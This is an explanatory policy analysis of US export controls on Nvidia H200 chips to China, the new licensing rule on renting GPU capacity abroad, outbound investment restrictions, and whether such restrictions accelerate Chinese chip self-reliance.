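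A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, estimated that the 50% cap would still have allowed sales of about 900,000 H200-equivalents, compared with Huawei's expected 2026 output of about 390,000. By that estimate, using the whole allowance would have roughly tripled the compute that Chinese companies could add.

China has limited its companies' purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips more strictly than the United States has. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. According to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies each received only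 about 10,000, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would add roughly a fifth to China's total compute.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. She didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Sales are still legal with a licence, but for now almost no chips are available through this channel.

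### The rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, by renting time on somebody else's. They already needed a licence to buy advanced chips for their subsidiaries abroad, as the Commerce Department confirmed in guidance in May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). That requirement didn't cover renting, a gap Egan and Heim had pointed out in 2023. They opposed a blanket ban, partly because it could push China towards its own suppliers. They wanted cloud companies to identify large customers so that officials could cut off the dangerous ones.

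A new rule, in effect since 19 November, restricts these rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have Chinese parent companies. The requirement applies worldwide, and it also covers data centres that already have the chips and take on such customers later.

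"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At 40% of their full speed, 750 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the 2025 investment rule bans a deal. At that speed, they could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months.

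Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting up a cluster. Operators already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The public can comment until 19 January, so the details may change.

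The investment rule would not have closed this gap. An American fund can buy part of a Malaysian data centre that rents chips to Moonshot, because the data centre isn't a Chinese company. But the same officials now work on both problems. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury, which runs the outbound program, wrote and directed the chip rule with the National Security Council.

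Moonshot expects that the gap between its releases could at least double if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a company's forecast about a rule that was a week old, but it suggests that a ban on renting chips to Moonshot could slow its releases even though it has plenty of money and a $50 billion valuation.

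Z.ai's delay is weaker evidence because work on the delayed model, GLM-5.5, was already slowing before the new chip rule. Z.ai had planned to release it in November, but American developers had made it harder to train models on their systems' answers. Meanwhile, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three or four times its size.

### Selling chips to companies that Americans may not fund

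The combination of rules can look strange in ByteDance's case. The company is private, so if it has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, the 2025 rule bans Americans from buying new shares in it. The proposed rule would ban such purchases because ByteDance develops AI, regardless of how much computation it uses. Yet the US government approved ByteDance as a buyer of H200 chips.

Rhodium Group noted that the proposed ban is inconsistent with the administration's otherwise relaxed technology controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the chip sales risked "turbocharging" China's pursuit of technological and military dominance.

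Supporters of the sales can answer that a share purchase gives ByteDance cash it can spend on anything, including Huawei's chips, while a chip sale moves cash from ByteDance to Nvidia. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that sales divert money from Nvidia's Chinese competitors, pay for American research and keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. It opposes the 25% charge because the charge makes the American chips less attractive.

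That answer works better for Chinese chipmakers than for Chinese AI developers. Selling an H200 probably takes a sale from Huawei. But a large developer with plenty of money but too few chips gains a lot from another 10,000 chips and almost nothing from another American shareholder. The United States was withholding capital that companies like ByteDance could easily replace, while offering them the chips they lacked.

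The argument about reliance also holds only if the Chinese government lets companies stay dependent. Scissors (2026) argues in *US-China* that Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others failed to grasp that Xi Jinping intends to make China less dependent on the rest of the world. The chips held in Hong Kong support his view.

### Whether restrictions speed up Chinese self-reliance

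Critics of both tools argue that each restriction gives China another reason to replace what it can no longer get. Their argument is stronger for chip controls. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found the restrictions had benefited Chinese companies. AI Central argues that repeated reversals in American policy taught Chinese planners not to depend on American chips, which would make an unpredictable policy worse than a consistently strict or lenient one.

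Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often software developers made their own copies of public code for language models around major American policy announcements. Copies rose by 0.143 per repository per week for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less compute. These findings fit the critics' argument, but language models were also booming worldwide in those years, and the results don't prove that the controls caused the change.

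Jin and colleagues note that China's 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans, which cover 2016 to 2025, had already made self-reliance a national priority. China's progress is also easy to overstate. Rhodium Group warns that Huawei used two obscure design firms as proxies to obtain chips illicitly, so some apparent progress was not domestic. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

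Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) gives the most useful estimates for weighing these claims. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies in 2030:

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies | 5 times as much | 3 times as much |
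| Enforces strict controls on chips and rentals | 17 times as much | 5 times as much |

Strict controls leave a larger American lead in both columns. But critics claim that strictness itself moves China from the left column to the right. If that were completely true, the United States would have a fivefold lead under either policy and would have given up the revenue for nothing. If strictness speeds up Chinese production by less than that, the strict policy still gives a larger lead in 2030. These scenarios have uncertain inputs and stop in 2030, while a mature Chinese chip industry would last much longer.

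The argument that restrictions push China to develop its own capabilities is weaker against investment rules than against chip controls. China has to master some of the hardest manufacturing in the world to replace Nvidia's chips, and what its engineers learn will remain useful after the controls end. A developer that loses an American shareholder only has to find another investor. China already had many investors, so it learns little from replacing the American ones.

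Chip controls gave China a much stronger reason to spend public money on its chipmakers than a ban on investing in them would. China set up its $47.5 billion chip fund eight months before the 2025 investment rule took effect, though a ban could still encourage it to spend more.
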